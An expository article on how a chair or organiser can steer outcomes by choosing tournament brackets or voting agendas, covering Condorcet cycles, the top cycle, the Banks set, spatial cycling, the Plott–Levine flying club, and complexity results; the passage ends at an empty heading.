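# Controlling who wins by choosing the bracket or the agenda: seeding, voting order and tournament manipulation

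## Brackets and voting agendas as the same structure

In a knockout tournament, players meet in pairs, the loser of each match is eliminated, and the last player left wins. Wimbledon and March Madness, the American college basketball championship, both work this way. Many committees and parliaments choose among several options in a similar way, by voting on two, dropping the loser, and putting the winner up against the next option until only one remains. In both settings the result can depend on who meets whom and when, so whoever sets the order has some power over the outcome. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have examined this power since the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists took it up later.

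Vu, Altman and Shoham (2009), in *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments*, call knockout tournaments and voting by agenda "isomorphic", meaning that each can be translated into the other without loss. Candidates correspond to players, a majority vote between two candidates to a match, and the voting agenda to the tournament schedule. Vassilevska Williams (2016), in *Knockout Tournaments*, treats majority voting rules in general as tournaments, because they pick a winner from pairwise comparisons alone.

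The results come from a *tournament graph*, which records who beats whom for every pair. One can draw it as dots with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, so four players need six arrows. In sport the arrows reflect playing strength, and in a vote an arrow from A to B means that more voters prefer A to B than B to A.

The order comes from a binary tree. The leaves at the bottom hold the players. Each node above them holds the winner of the match between the two entries below it, and the top node holds the champion. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, edited by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), represents a knockout tournament as a pair (T, S), where T is the tree and S is the seeding, the rule that assigns each player to a leaf. Given the graph, the tree and the seeding, anyone can fill in the winners from the leaves upward. With n players this takes n − 1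 matches, since each match removes one player.

The players or voters determine the graph of which option beats which, and the organiser or chair chooses the bracket or agenda. This simple model assumes that there are no ties and that a given pair produces the same result whenever it meets. For a committee, these assumptions hold when an odd number of voters rank all the options without ties and vote sincerely, backing the option they prefer at each step without looking ahead.

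### Three voters and three options

Suppose three voters choose among options A, B and C. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Social choice theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French thinker who discovered it.

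Now let the group use the *amendment procedure*: it votes on two options, and the winner meets the next on the list. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, liken the procedure to an elimination tournament and place it in English-speaking democracies, several Scandinavian countries and Switzerland. The chair has three orders to choose from:

- A meets B first. A wins, then loses to C.
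- B meets C first. B wins, then loses to A.
- A meets C first. C wins, then loses to B.

The option that enters last always wins. Each option in the circle loses to exactly one other, and the first vote eliminates the only option that could have beaten the last one. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore make A, B or C win without changing anybody's vote.

This procedure can be drawn as a tree in which one new leaf joins at each level, so Bredereck, Chen and colleagues treat it as a special case of voting on a binary tree in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015). Miller points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) that members of parliament cast a sequence of yes or no votes on motions and amendments, so the match between two options can be hard to spot in practice.

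Some parliamentary agendas fit the bracket less neatly. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) contrasts the Anglo-American agenda, which is the amendment procedure, with a Euro-Latin one, in which members vote on whether to approve the first option, then, if that fails, the second, and so on. Each vote in this *successive procedure* sets one option against everything still on the list, so it is not a match between two contestants, though the chair still controls the order.

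### Four players and three draws

A sports bracket is usually more balanced than a ladder. Suppose there are four players, x, y, z and a favourite f, whom the organiser wants to win. Player f beats x, x beats y, y beats f, and z loses to everybody. The voters from the last example would produce the same graph if f, x and y replaced A, B and C and all three voters ranked z last.

The organiser has only three different ways to pair the players:

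| First-round matches | Final | Champion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f–z and x–y | f–x | f |
| x–z and f–y | x–y | x |
| y–z and f–x | y–f | y |

Whoever meets z in the first round wins the title. That player effectively has a bye, while the match between the other two eliminates the only player who could have beaten them. Meeting z first therefore helps a player in the same way that entering the agenda late helps an option in a committee vote. Removing z from the first draw leaves the agenda "x against y, winner against f".

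No draw lets z win. De Baets and De Santis (2024), in *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners*, show that with four players, there is always at least one who cannot win under any draw. Four players have six possible matches, which produce six wins. A champion needs two wins, so four potential champions would need eight in total.

With eight players the obstacle disappears. De Baets and De Santis built a tournament graph on eight candidates and gave eight seedings, each producing a different winner. Each match is decided by a majority vote in a commission, and nine voters are enough to generate the graph. The example rules out any general guarantee that a clever draw cannot make a weak candidate win, but because it was constructed for this purpose, it does not establish that real committees or leagues are so easy to steer.

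De Baets and De Santis also rely on an older theorem by McGarvey, who proved that every tournament graph arises from some set of voter rankings. This means that for any league's results, some electorate would produce the same ones. Stearns later showed that m + 2 voters suffice when the number of candidates m is even.

### Counting the draws

Four players can fill four leaves in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, but the table has only three rows because seedings that differ only by left-right swaps count as the same *draw*. Writing z–f instead of f–z changes no match, and neither does exchanging the two halves of the bracket.

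A bracket for n players has n − 1 joints, one for each match, and one can flip the two sides of each joint independently of the others. Every draw therefore appears 2^(n−1) times among the n! seedings, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The number of draws is

n! / 2^(n−1).

For four players this gives 24/8 = 3 possible draws, and for eight it gives 40,320/128 = 315. Sixteen players have 638,512,875. For 32 players, Vu and colleagues put the number at about 1.2 × 10^26, and a computer checking a trillion draws a second would need nearly four million years to check them all. A Wimbledon singles event has 128 players, which would allow about 2.27 × 10^177 draws if the organisers could place players freely.

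A ladder-shaped agenda with m options has m!/2 distinct orders (twelve for four options), because only the two options in the opening vote are interchangeable.

### Strong players and fair trees

A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. As long as those results stand, such a candidate wins under any tree and any seeding the organiser chooses. Neither example above has a Condorcet winner.

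The *top cycle* is the smallest non-empty group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the four-player example, the top cycle consists of f, x and y. The champion comes from the top cycle whatever the tree, because its members can lose only to each other, so at least one survives every round.

A *king* is a player who beats every other player directly or through one intermediary. Player f is a king because f beats x and z directly, and x beats y. The kings form the *uncovered set*. Every tournament graph has at least one king, since any player with the most wins is a king. To see why, suppose K has the most wins but doesn't beat some player b, either directly or through an intermediary. Then b beats K and everyone K beats, so b has more wins than K, which is a contradiction.

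Another four-player graph shows that a player can be in the top cycle without being a king. Let p beat q and r, let q beat r and s, let r beat s, and let s beat p. All four are in the top cycle, because the cycle p, q, r, s, p includes every player. But r is not a king, because its shortest path to q goes through both s and p, and a king can reach every other player through at most one intermediary.

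Whether r can win depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose p meets q, the winner meets s, and the winner of that match meets r. Then p beats q, s beats p, and r beats s to take the title with a single win. This tree is *unbalanced*, since some players need more wins than others. In a *balanced* bracket, every player needs the same number of wins to take the title, which is two with four players, three with eight, and seven with 128. Player r beats only one opponent in the field and so can never win a balanced bracket of four. Player s also beats only one opponent, so even a king may have no winning draw in a balanced bracket.

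Vu and colleagues proved that if the organiser may choose any tree, the player they favour has the best chance of winning in one where that player plays only the final. Most people would call that unfair, and most real knockouts use balanced brackets, which leave the organiser only the seeding to choose.

### What makes a problem hard

There are too many draws to check one by one, though a clever method might not need to check them all. Ten options have 1,814,400 amendment orders, but Bredereck and colleagues describe a method that doesn't try each one. Given the majority results, it finds a winning order, if one exists, in a number of steps that grows no faster than the cube of the number of options. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

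For many other problems, nobody has found a fast method, even though a proposed answer is easy to check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve and seconds to verify. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed bracket by playing out its n − 1 matches on paper, but nobody has found a fast method for finding one that produces the desired winner.

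Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that a fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, would yield a fast method for all the rest. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as these, so that a fast method for it would solve all of them quickly. Whether fast methods exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

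The tournament fixing problem asks whether some draw of a balanced bracket makes a given favourite win. Suksompong's 2021 survey, *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, reports that the problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the worst case as the number of players grows, and Fortnow notes that software may handle the cases people care about well even if P and NP differ. With sixteen players, for example, an organiser can use a laptop to try all 638 million draws.

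### Who can change the result

An organiser who chooses the tree or the seeding doesn't change any arrows in the tournament graph, but players and voters can reverse them. *Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments* (2024) therefore distinguishes choosing the seeding from coalition manipulation, in which a group of players arranges for some of its members to lose on purpose, and from bribery, in which somebody pays to flip a limited number of results. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025) draws the same distinctions, and counts both changing an existing seeding and computing a new one as tournament fixing.

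A single player in a knockout has no reason to lose a match on purpose, because one defeat ends their tournament. A group might have one of its players lose to a teammate who has a better chance against the next opponent. The counterpart in a committee is *strategic voting*, in which members vote at each step for the branch whose final result they prefer.

Organisers also differ in how freely they can choose the bracket or agenda. In parliaments, according to Bredereck and colleagues, the order of votes may depend on the Speaker, on the government, on when members submitted their proposals, or on conventions such as taking the status quo last. In sport, past results usually influence the seeding. A chair bound by such a convention may know which order would make the favourite win but be unable to choose it.

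## What a chair can achieve by ordering votes when voters are sincere

Suppose that members vote sincerely and that the chair knows how each of them ranks the options and can put the options to the vote in any order. How far the chair can steer the result then depends on the voting procedure.

### Two ways to work through a list

Bredereck and colleagues report that the parliaments of Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as well as the US Congress, use the amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option on the list.

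Under the successive procedure, members accept or reject the options one at a time, and the last option wins by default if all the others fail. A sincere member votes yes only if she prefers the current option to every later option. The winner is therefore the first option that a majority ranks above every later option. The same authors list fourteen European countries that use this procedure: France, Germany, Austria, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Denmark, Norway and Iceland. Some writers call the amendment procedure Scandinavian, but Sweden is the only Scandinavian country listed as using it.

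The two procedures can choose different winners even when the votes contain no cycle. Suppose one voter ranks a over b over c, another b over a over c, and the third c over a over b. Option a beats both of the others, so it wins under the amendment procedure in any order. If the chair instead runs the successive procedure in the order a, b, c, then option a fails because only one voter ranks it first. Option b then passes because two voters prefer it to c, although a majority prefers a to b.

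### Who can win under the amendment procedure

With no ties, an option can win under some order of the amendment procedure if and only if it is in the top cycle. Bredereck and colleagues credit this result to the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who published it in 1977. The "only if" direction is already clear, since no tree lets an option from outside the top cycle win. The "if" direction requires showing that every member of the top cycle wins under some order the chair can choose.

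To make her favourite option f win, the chair needs an ordering of all m options that starts with f and in which each option beats the next, so that f beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on down to xₘ. She then introduces the options in reverse order. In the first vote, xₘ₋₁ beats xₘ. Then xₘ₋₂ enters and beats xₘ₋₁. Each new option beats the previous winner, until f enters last and beats x₂.

The path starts with f alone and grows one option at a time. Each new option goes at the end or between two neighbours, wherever every option on the path still beats the next. Suppose nothing more will fit and some option v is still missing. If the last option on the path beat v, v could go on the end, so v must beat the last option. If the second-to-last option beat v, v would fit between those two, so v must beat that one as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier option, so v beats everything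 on the path, including f.

This is true of every missing option, so the missing options form a group whose members all beat every option outside it. Of any two such groups, one must contain the other, because if each had a member that the other lacked, those two members would have to beat each other. The top cycle is the smallest such group, so it contains only missing options, and f is not in it. Therefore, if f is in the top cycle, the path can't get stuck before it has visited every option.

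In the earlier graph, r beats only s, s beats p, and p beats q. The path from r is therefore r, s, p, q, and reversing it gives q, p, s, r, the voting order that let r win.

The size of the top cycle therefore exactly measures the chair's power under this procedure. It contains either one option, in which case the order makes no difference, or at least three. It can't contain two, because one would beat the other.

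The winner can be an option that nobody would defend. Take three voters and four options:

- The first voter ranks v over w over x over y.
- The second ranks x over y over v over w.
- The third ranks y over v over w over x.

All three committee members prefer v to w, but the chair can still get w chosen. By two votes to one, w beats x, x beats y and y beats v, so w is in the top cycle. If the chair takes the options in the order v, y, x, w, each option beats the one before it, and the committee chooses w after three majority votes.

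### Who can win under the successive procedure

A Condorcet winner is certain to win under the amendment procedure, wherever it is on the list. Under the successive procedure, it is certain to win only in one of the last two places. No earlier option can then pass, because an option passes only if a majority prefers it to everything after it, including the Condorcet winner. When the Condorcet winner is put to the vote, at most one rival is left, which it beats. If it is higher on the list, several rivals are left, and voters who prefer any of them to it vote no, so it can lose.

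Every member of the top cycle can also win under the successive procedure, and sometimes options outside it can too, like b in the three-voter example. But no voting order lets the chair elect an option that loses to every other one. In last place, it could win only by beating the option just before it, and it loses to that option. In any earlier place, it would need a majority over options that beat it.

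Bredereck and colleagues find a winning order by building the list from the back:

1. Put the favourite last.
2. Look for an option that a majority does *not* prefer to everything already on the list, and put it in front.
3. Repeat until every option is on the list or none of the remaining ones qualifies.

Each option added to the list this way will fail when its turn comes, so the favourite wins. If the method stops early, no order works, because each remaining option would gain a majority against everything on the list. Once only one of them was left in front of the listed options, it would pass.

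The method exploits vote splitting, as the four-option example shows. Let w be the favourite again. Option v can't go directly in front of w, because all three voters prefer v to w. Option x can, because only one voter prefers it to w. Then y can go in front of x, because only one voter prefers it to both x and w. Only one voter ranks v above all three other options, so v can now go first. The order is v, y, x, w, as before, and v loses the first vote even though every voter prefers it to w.

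With n voters and m options, the number of steps grows in proportion to n × m². For the amendment procedure, Bredereck and colleagues first identify the top cycle, then list all its members so that each beats the next, and reverse the list. Counting votes again takes on the order of n × m² steps, and the search adds on the order of m³. They suggest that the extra work may make the amendment procedure more resistant to control, but a computer can do either calculation for a dozen options in an instant.

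### How often real preferences give the chair a choice

A chair's power in practice depends on how often voters' preferences leave her a choice. Bredereck and colleagues ran both methods on 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a library of real-world preference data donated by research groups. They used every set with complete rankings and an odd number of voters. Of these, 108 had three or four options, one had seven, and 26 had between 14 and 242. For each set, they excluded the original winner and counted how many of the other options a chair could make win.

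| Average share of other options that a chair could make win | Successive | Amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three or four options | 15.7% | 0% |
| Five or more options | 8.1% | 3.5% |

The zero means that all 108 smaller sets had a Condorcet winner. Even under the successive procedure, the chair of a small committee could on average promote fewer than one in six of the losing options. The authors conclude that most European and Latin parliaments should switch to the amendment procedure.

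The data are better evidence for the ranking of the two procedures than for the safety of either, because nobody chose the options in the data to influence a vote. In a parliament, a member can draft an amendment specifically to create a cycle, which the chair could then exploit by choosing the order of votes.

Newer rules have not removed the problem. In 2022, Horan and Sprumont proposed a *two-stage majoritarian rule*, which shortlists every option that doesn't lose to any option ahead of it on the agenda, then picks the last option on the shortlist. Yang (2023) showed in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* that a chair can quickly find a winning order for this rule too. If there are no ties, the chair can use the path of victories from the earlier proof without reversing it. When f comes first and each later option loses to the one just ahead of it, only f is shortlisted,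 so f wins.

### When the chair can also invent the options

So far the chair has only ordered a fixed list of options. Fischbacher and Schudy point out that some chairs choose the voting procedure or decide which options reach a vote, and that some are the only people who can add a new option. A chair who can add options can do far more than one who can only order them.

Spatial models of voting treat policies as points in a space, with one dimension for each issue. Each voter has an *ideal point* and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. With a single issue, such as the size of one budget, the median voter's ideal point beats every other policy, so no order of votes can defeat it. With two or more issues, there is almost never an unbeaten point. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that without one, a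 sequence of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. Miller (2014) calls this the Global Cycling Theorem in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

A small example shows how the votes travel. Three members are setting the budgets for roads and schools, in millions above or below last year's. Member A wants no change, or (0, 0). Member B wants four million more for roads, (4, 0), and member C wants three million more for schools, (0, 3). The budget on the table is (1, 1), a reasonable compromise. The chair makes four proposals, each of which goes up against the winner of the vote before:

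| New proposal (roads, schools) | Members in favour | Distance from (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2.1, 2.5) | B and C | 1.9 |
| (2.1, −2.4) | A and B | 3.6 |
| (−2, −2.4) | A and C | 4.5 |
| (4.6, 6.4) | B and C | 6.5 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. The members end up spending eleven million more than last year, although none wanted to add more than four million. All three are further from their ideal points than at the start.

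The chair reflects the current policy across the line through two members' ideal points. Each of the two is exactly as far from the mirror image as from the current policy, so both slightly prefer a proposal that stops just short of the mirror image. The third member may lose a great deal but is outvoted. By repeating this with a different pair each time, the chair can move the policy as far out as she likes.

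McKelvey's 1976 proof assumed preferences based on distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences, with the slightly weaker conclusion that a path links *almost* any two points.

This result made many voting theorists pessimistic about majority rule. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, argue that it overstates the chair's power, and they list the conditions it needs. The chair must know everyone's preferences. The members must act on even tiny differences. In the example, B supports the first proposal because it is 3.14 away from B's ideal point and the existing budget is 3.16 away. The members must also vote sincerely, which is natural if the chair reveals one proposal at a time, but much less so if she has to announce the whole list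 in advance and members can work out the final outcome.

The path starts from the status quo, but Anglo-American parliamentary rules normally put the status quo in the final vote, so whatever survives the earlier rounds must beat it directly. In the example, (4.6, 6.4) would lose unanimously to (1, 1). Under this rule, a chair can do no better than to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the policy she likes best among those that beat the status quo.

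The remaining limit is the length of the path, which Feld and colleagues measure with the *yolk*. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. It marks the centre of the voters' preferences, and its radius reflects how far they are from having an unbeaten point. In the budget example, the yolk is the circle of radius 1 around (1, 1), which touches all three sides of the triangle of ideal points.

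A successful proposal can't go beyond the mirror image of the current policy in some median line. Since every median line touches the yolk, one vote can move the policy away from the centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. Three votes could take the budget at most 6 units from (1, 1), so the chair in the example needed all four to reach 6.5. If the radius were a tenth as large, she would need at least 33 votes to go that far, and the proposals would have to swing widely back and forth across the space. Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to produce outcomes near the centre. This seems right for a chair in an ordinary meeting, but it gives little reassurance when the yolk is large, as it can be in a small and divided committee.

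### When the chair doesn't know all the votes

Everything so far has assumed that the chair knows how each pairwise vote would go. Lang, Pini, Rossi, Venable and Walsh dropped this assumption in 2007, in work on groups of agents who must decide together before everyone has revealed their preferences. They started from a tournament graph with some arrows missing and asked four questions about each candidate:

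- Will it win under every agenda, however the gaps are filled?
- Could the gaps be filled so that it wins under every agenda?
- However the gaps are filled, will some agenda make it win?
- Could the gaps be filled so that some agenda makes it win?

Computers can answer all four quickly. But Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, showed that the graph leaves out information the chair may need. Suppose there is only one voter, who has said only that A is better than B. The graph has an arrow from A to B and no arrows to or from C. Adding arrows from B to C and from C to A produces a cycle, so B seems able to win under some agenda. But one voter's ranking can't contain a cycle. A beats B however the voter ranks C, so B can't win under any agenda.

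Pini and colleagues therefore worked from the voters' incomplete rankings. The first two questions remain easy, but the last one becomes NP-complete when votes carry different weights, as they do at shareholder meetings. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed answers can be checked quickly.) This is still true if the agenda must be a balanced tree.

The third question is closest to what a manipulative chair wants to know. Pini and colleagues take a yes to mean that the chair can make the candidate win, but the definition allows a different agenda for each way of filling in the missing preferences. A yes is therefore useful only to a chair who learns those preferences before setting the agenda.

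Bredereck and colleagues showed that when voters' rankings are incomplete, it is NP-hard to tell whether an option can still win under either parliamentary procedure, even if the voting order is known and all votes have equal weight. Telling whether an option is *certain* to win takes polynomial time under the successive procedure, but a polynomial-time method for the amendment procedure would imply that P = NP.

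Both questions are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of options, which means that when this number stays small, the computation grows slowly as voters are added. The general guarantee for the amendment procedure is of only theoretical interest, because the bound on the number of steps already has more than 26,000 digits with three options. For a few options and equal votes, trying the possible cases is more sensible.

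### A chair who needs no information

*Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) shows that a chair who knows nothing about the votes can still do surprisingly well when the committee has to rank all the options, as a hiring committee does when its first choice might decline the job. The chair offers one pair at a time, and the majority decides which goes higher. If the committee has put x above y and y above z, then x automatically goes above z, and the chair can't ask for a vote on x and z.

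The chair's best approach is *insertion sort*, a standard sorting method. She starts with a vote between the two candidates she likes least. She then takes her third-least favourite and pits it against the candidates already ranked, from the top down, until it wins a vote or reaches the bottom. She repeats this with each candidate in turn, working up to her favourite.

Suppose the chair prefers Ana to Ben and Ben to Cal, while majorities prefer Ana to Cal, Cal to Ben and Ben to Ana. She first offers Ben against Cal, and Cal wins. She then offers Ana against Cal, and Ana wins. These two votes settle the ranking as Ana, Cal, Ben, so the committee never votes on Ana against Ben, which Ana would have lost. If the chair had offered that pair second, Ben would have won and the ranking would have been Cal, Ben, Ana, the reverse of what she wanted.

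Curello and Sinander call a strategy *regret-free* if, whatever the majorities turn out to be, no other reachable ranking matches the chair's preference on every pair that the strategy's ranking does, plus at least one more. Insertion sort is regret-free, and the proof has two steps.

Whenever the chair and the majority both prefer x to y, insertion sort ranks x above y. The chair inserts x once y is already ranked, comparing x with the ranked alternatives from the top down. Either x beats an alternative above y and is placed above both, or it reaches y and beats it.

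Second, any other ranking that the chair could have reached must contain two neighbours, x directly above y, that insertion sort put the other way round. Neighbours in a final ranking must have met in a vote, so a majority prefers x to y. If the chair also preferred x, insertion sort would have put x first. She therefore prefers y, so the other ranking goes against her preference on this pair where insertion sort follows it, and can't be better for her on every pair.

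The result assumes that the committee would decide a given pair the same way whenever it came up, as it would if members voted sincerely. Knowing the votes in advance can still help a chair, particularly one who cares only about who comes first, as a four-candidate example from Curello and Sinander shows. Suppose the chair prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cal, and Cal to Dee. This time Ana beats only Dee, Dee beats only Cal, Cal beats Ana and Ben, and Ben beats Ana and Dee. Insertion sort gives the ranking Ben, Ana, Dee, Cal. A chair who knew the votes could have reached Ana, Dee, Cal, Ben. That ranking puts Ana first but Ben last, so neither ranking is better for the chair on every pair.

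Insertion sort puts the same candidate on top as an amendment agenda that runs from the chair's least favourite to her favourite. A chair who doesn't know the votes and must pick a single winner can therefore use this order by default. In the four-candidate case, it gives her Ben, her second choice. If she knew the votes, she could use the order Ben, Cal, Dee, Ana and get her first choice.

### The flying club

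The best-known attempt to use an agenda to influence a real group's decision took place in a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had narrowed the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members had strong opinions. The club was to make its choice by majority vote at a single meeting. Charles Plott and Michael Levine, who were both members, had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

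A meeting can't vote on hundreds of fleets one by one, so it has to vote on groups of them, for example by settling the number of planes before the types. Suppose the choice is between six and seven planes, and between a fleet of small planes only and one that includes a large plane. Three members rank the four fleets like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
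| 1 | six, all small | seven, one large | six, one large | seven, all small |
| 2 | six, one large | six, all small | seven, one large | seven, all small |
| 3 | seven, one large | six, all small | six, one large | seven, all small |

Suppose each member votes for the group that contains their favourite fleet. If the chair first asks about the number of planes, members 1 and 2 choose six, and then members 1 and 3 choose all small planes. If she first asks whether to have a large plane, members 2 and 3 vote yes, and then members 1 and 3 choose seven planes. Six small planes would beat every other fleet head to head, but they lose when the questions are asked in the second order.

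Such votes are harder to predict than a vote between two options, because a sincere member has no single obvious way to compare groups of options. Member 1's favourite and least favourite fleets both contain only small planes, so a hopeful member 1 would vote against the large plane and a cautious one would vote for it. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) treats each member as choosing at random among several decision rules, so it can be used to predict how a committee is likely to vote even when the rule each member follows is unknown.

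Levine and Plott first reported on the club and several series of laboratory experiments together in a 1975 working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*. They concluded that the grouping of alternatives is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that the influence is systematic enough to model. They later published the work as two articles, in the *Virginia Law Review* in 1977 and the *American Economic Review* in 1978.

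The experiments are the main evidence, because the club met only once and nobody can rerun the meeting with the questions in another order. Plott and Levine also wanted a particular result and took part in the process, so they could have influenced it in other ways or been lucky. They concluded from the laboratory results that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Control through the agenda alone appeared possible "within a range of circumstances", but they did not yet know the boundaries of that range.

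Plott and Merlob later tested a less direct kind of control in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*. The organiser couldn't dictate the choice and knew little about what members wanted, but decided who sat on each subcommittee, who chaired it, which alternatives it could consider and what voting procedure it used. That was enough to steer the group's decisions towards the organiser's preferences, and the participants thought the process was fair.

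## What is left to the chair when voters look ahead

Members who know the agenda and one another's preferences can vote strategically instead of backing the option they prefer in each vote. Robin Farquharson analysed such voting in 1969 by repeatedly eliminating every voting plan that some other plan always matches or improves on. McKelvey and Niemi later showed that *backward induction* gives the same result. This method starts with the possible final votes, where members back the option they prefer. Once the winner of each is known, the vote before them can be treated as a choice between those winners.

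Majorities of the three members prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If B meets C first and the winner meets A, sincere voters choose B and then A. Members who look ahead see that B would lose to A in the second vote, while C would beat A. The first vote is therefore a choice between A and C, and two of the three prefer C. One of those two ranks B first, C second and A third, so she has to vote against her favourite to prevent A from winning.

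The chair loses very little power when voters look ahead, because she can still make any option in the cycle win. C wins if A is last, A wins if B is last, and B wins if C is last. A chair who wants A must now put B last instead of A. She can get the wrong winner if she misjudges whether the members look ahead.

### A shortcut for long agendas

With four options, the chair can lose some power when voters look ahead. An example is the earlier committee of three, which chose w by voting sincerely in the order v, y, x, w, although all its members prefer v to w. Majorities in that committee prefer v to both w and x, y to both v and w, w to x, and x to y.

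An amendment agenda with four options contains seven possible votes, and one with ten contains 511, so working through the whole tree soon becomes tedious. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, by the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, gives a shortcut for majority rule with fully strategic members. The method starts with the last option on the agenda as the first entry in a new list, then works backward through the other options. If an option beats every entry so far, it becomes the next entry. If it doesn't, the previous entry is repeated. The final entry is the winner.

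| Option, starting from the back | Does it beat every entry so far? | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w | | w |
| x | No, it loses to w | w |
| y | Yes | y |
| v | No, it loses to y | y |

So y wins instead of w. The entries are the outcomes that members can still bring about. If the committee keeps v, it can drop v at any later vote and get the outcome that follows from there. So v survives to the end only if a majority prefers it to all of those outcomes. If v would fail that test, keeping it only delays its removal and leads to one of the later entries. The most recent entry either is that outcome or beats it, so the members drop v straight away. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, prove that the same test determines whether an option survives under any voting quota, not only simple majority.

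### The Banks set

The shortcut also shows which options a chair can make win. The distinct entries form a chain in which each option beats all those entered before it. In the table, the chain contains only y and w, and y beats w. Every option that never became an entry lost to at least one member of the chain. The winner therefore beats every other member of the chain, and no option outside the chain beats all of its members.

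The converse also holds. Suppose the chair finds a chain headed by her favourite, and no option outside the chain beats every member of it. She puts the outside options first, in any order, and then the chain from top to bottom. If we work from the back, each chain member beats all the entries so far and becomes an entry itself, ending with the favourite. Each outside option then loses to some member of the chain, so the favourite remains the last entry and wins.

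The options that head such a chain form the *Banks set*. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, showed that they are exactly the possible winners of an amendment agenda with strategic voters. Miller, Grofman and Feld proposed the name in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*. The shortcut illustrates the duality in their title. Run forwards in time, it describes a committee that has no foresight but remembers every earlier winner, and accepts a new proposal only if it beats them all.

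Every member of the Banks set is a king. Suppose f heads the chain and some option b outside the chain beats f. Then b must lose to an option in the chain that f beats, so f reaches b through one intermediary. In the four-option committee, everyone prefers v to w, so any majority that prefers w to a third option also prefers v to that option. This means w can't reach v in two steps and is ruled out, but the chair can still get v, x or y. More generally, strategic voting under the amendment procedure never selects an option that is worse for everybody than some other option on the list.

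But the chair cannot make every king win. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein give an example with seven options, a to g. Option d beats e, f and g but loses to a, b and c. It is a king because e beats a, f beats b and g beats c. To win, d needs a chain with options that beat a, b and c. Among the options d beats, only e beats a, only f beats b and only g beats c, so the chain would need all three. No chain can hold all three, because e beats f, f beats g and g beats e. Whichever one the chair leaves out, a, b or c beats every option in the chain.

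A chair who would accept any member of the Banks set can find one by running the shortcut once on an arbitrary list. But Woeginger proved in 2003 that testing whether a *particular* favourite belongs to the set is NP-hard. Brandt and colleagues give a proof that turns a logic puzzle into a voting problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to statements so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition can be satisfied in three ways. In the voting version, each condition has an option that beats the favourite, and only the three options representing the ways to satisfy the condition can stop that option. The majorities are arranged so that options representing contradictory ways can't both join the chain. The chair can therefore make her favourite win only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem stays hard even with five voters.

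When voters are sincere, the chair can quickly work out whether some voting order would make a given option win. When voters look ahead, the committee in principle gains two protections, because the set of possible winners shrinks to the Banks set and it is hard to work out which options that set contains. This difficulty matters little in a meeting with six motions, where a computer can try every order. Shrinking the set can also offer little protection, since the Banks set almost always contains every option if the list is long and a coin toss decides each pair. Actual committees tend to be safe from the chair mainly because real preferences usually include a Condorcet winner.

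### The successive procedure gives away more

Under the successive procedure, members voting on an option compare it only with the outcome that would follow if they rejected it, so it doesn't have to beat a whole chain of options. We can find the result by taking the last option as the initial outcome and working backwards, replacing the current outcome with each earlier option that a majority prefers to it.

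For any favourite f in the top cycle, the chair can use the path of victories from the sincere case unreversed, with f first, so that each option beats the next. The last option starts as the outcome, and each earlier option in turn replaces the one after it, ending with f. An option outside the top cycle can't win, because once a member of the top cycle is the current outcome, only another member can replace it. The possible winners are therefore exactly the top cycle, as Miller showed in 1977.

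In the four-option committee, the order w, x, y, v gets w chosen again. If members reject w, they will get x, and two of the three prefer w to x. They therefore accept w, even though they know all three would rather have v.

Looking ahead still helps these committees, because a Condorcet winner now wins from any place on the list. When voters were sincere, it was sure to win only from the last two places. Now, when its turn comes, a majority prefers it to whatever would be chosen otherwise, and no option placed before it can beat it.

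### Quotas, positions and real parliamentary agendas

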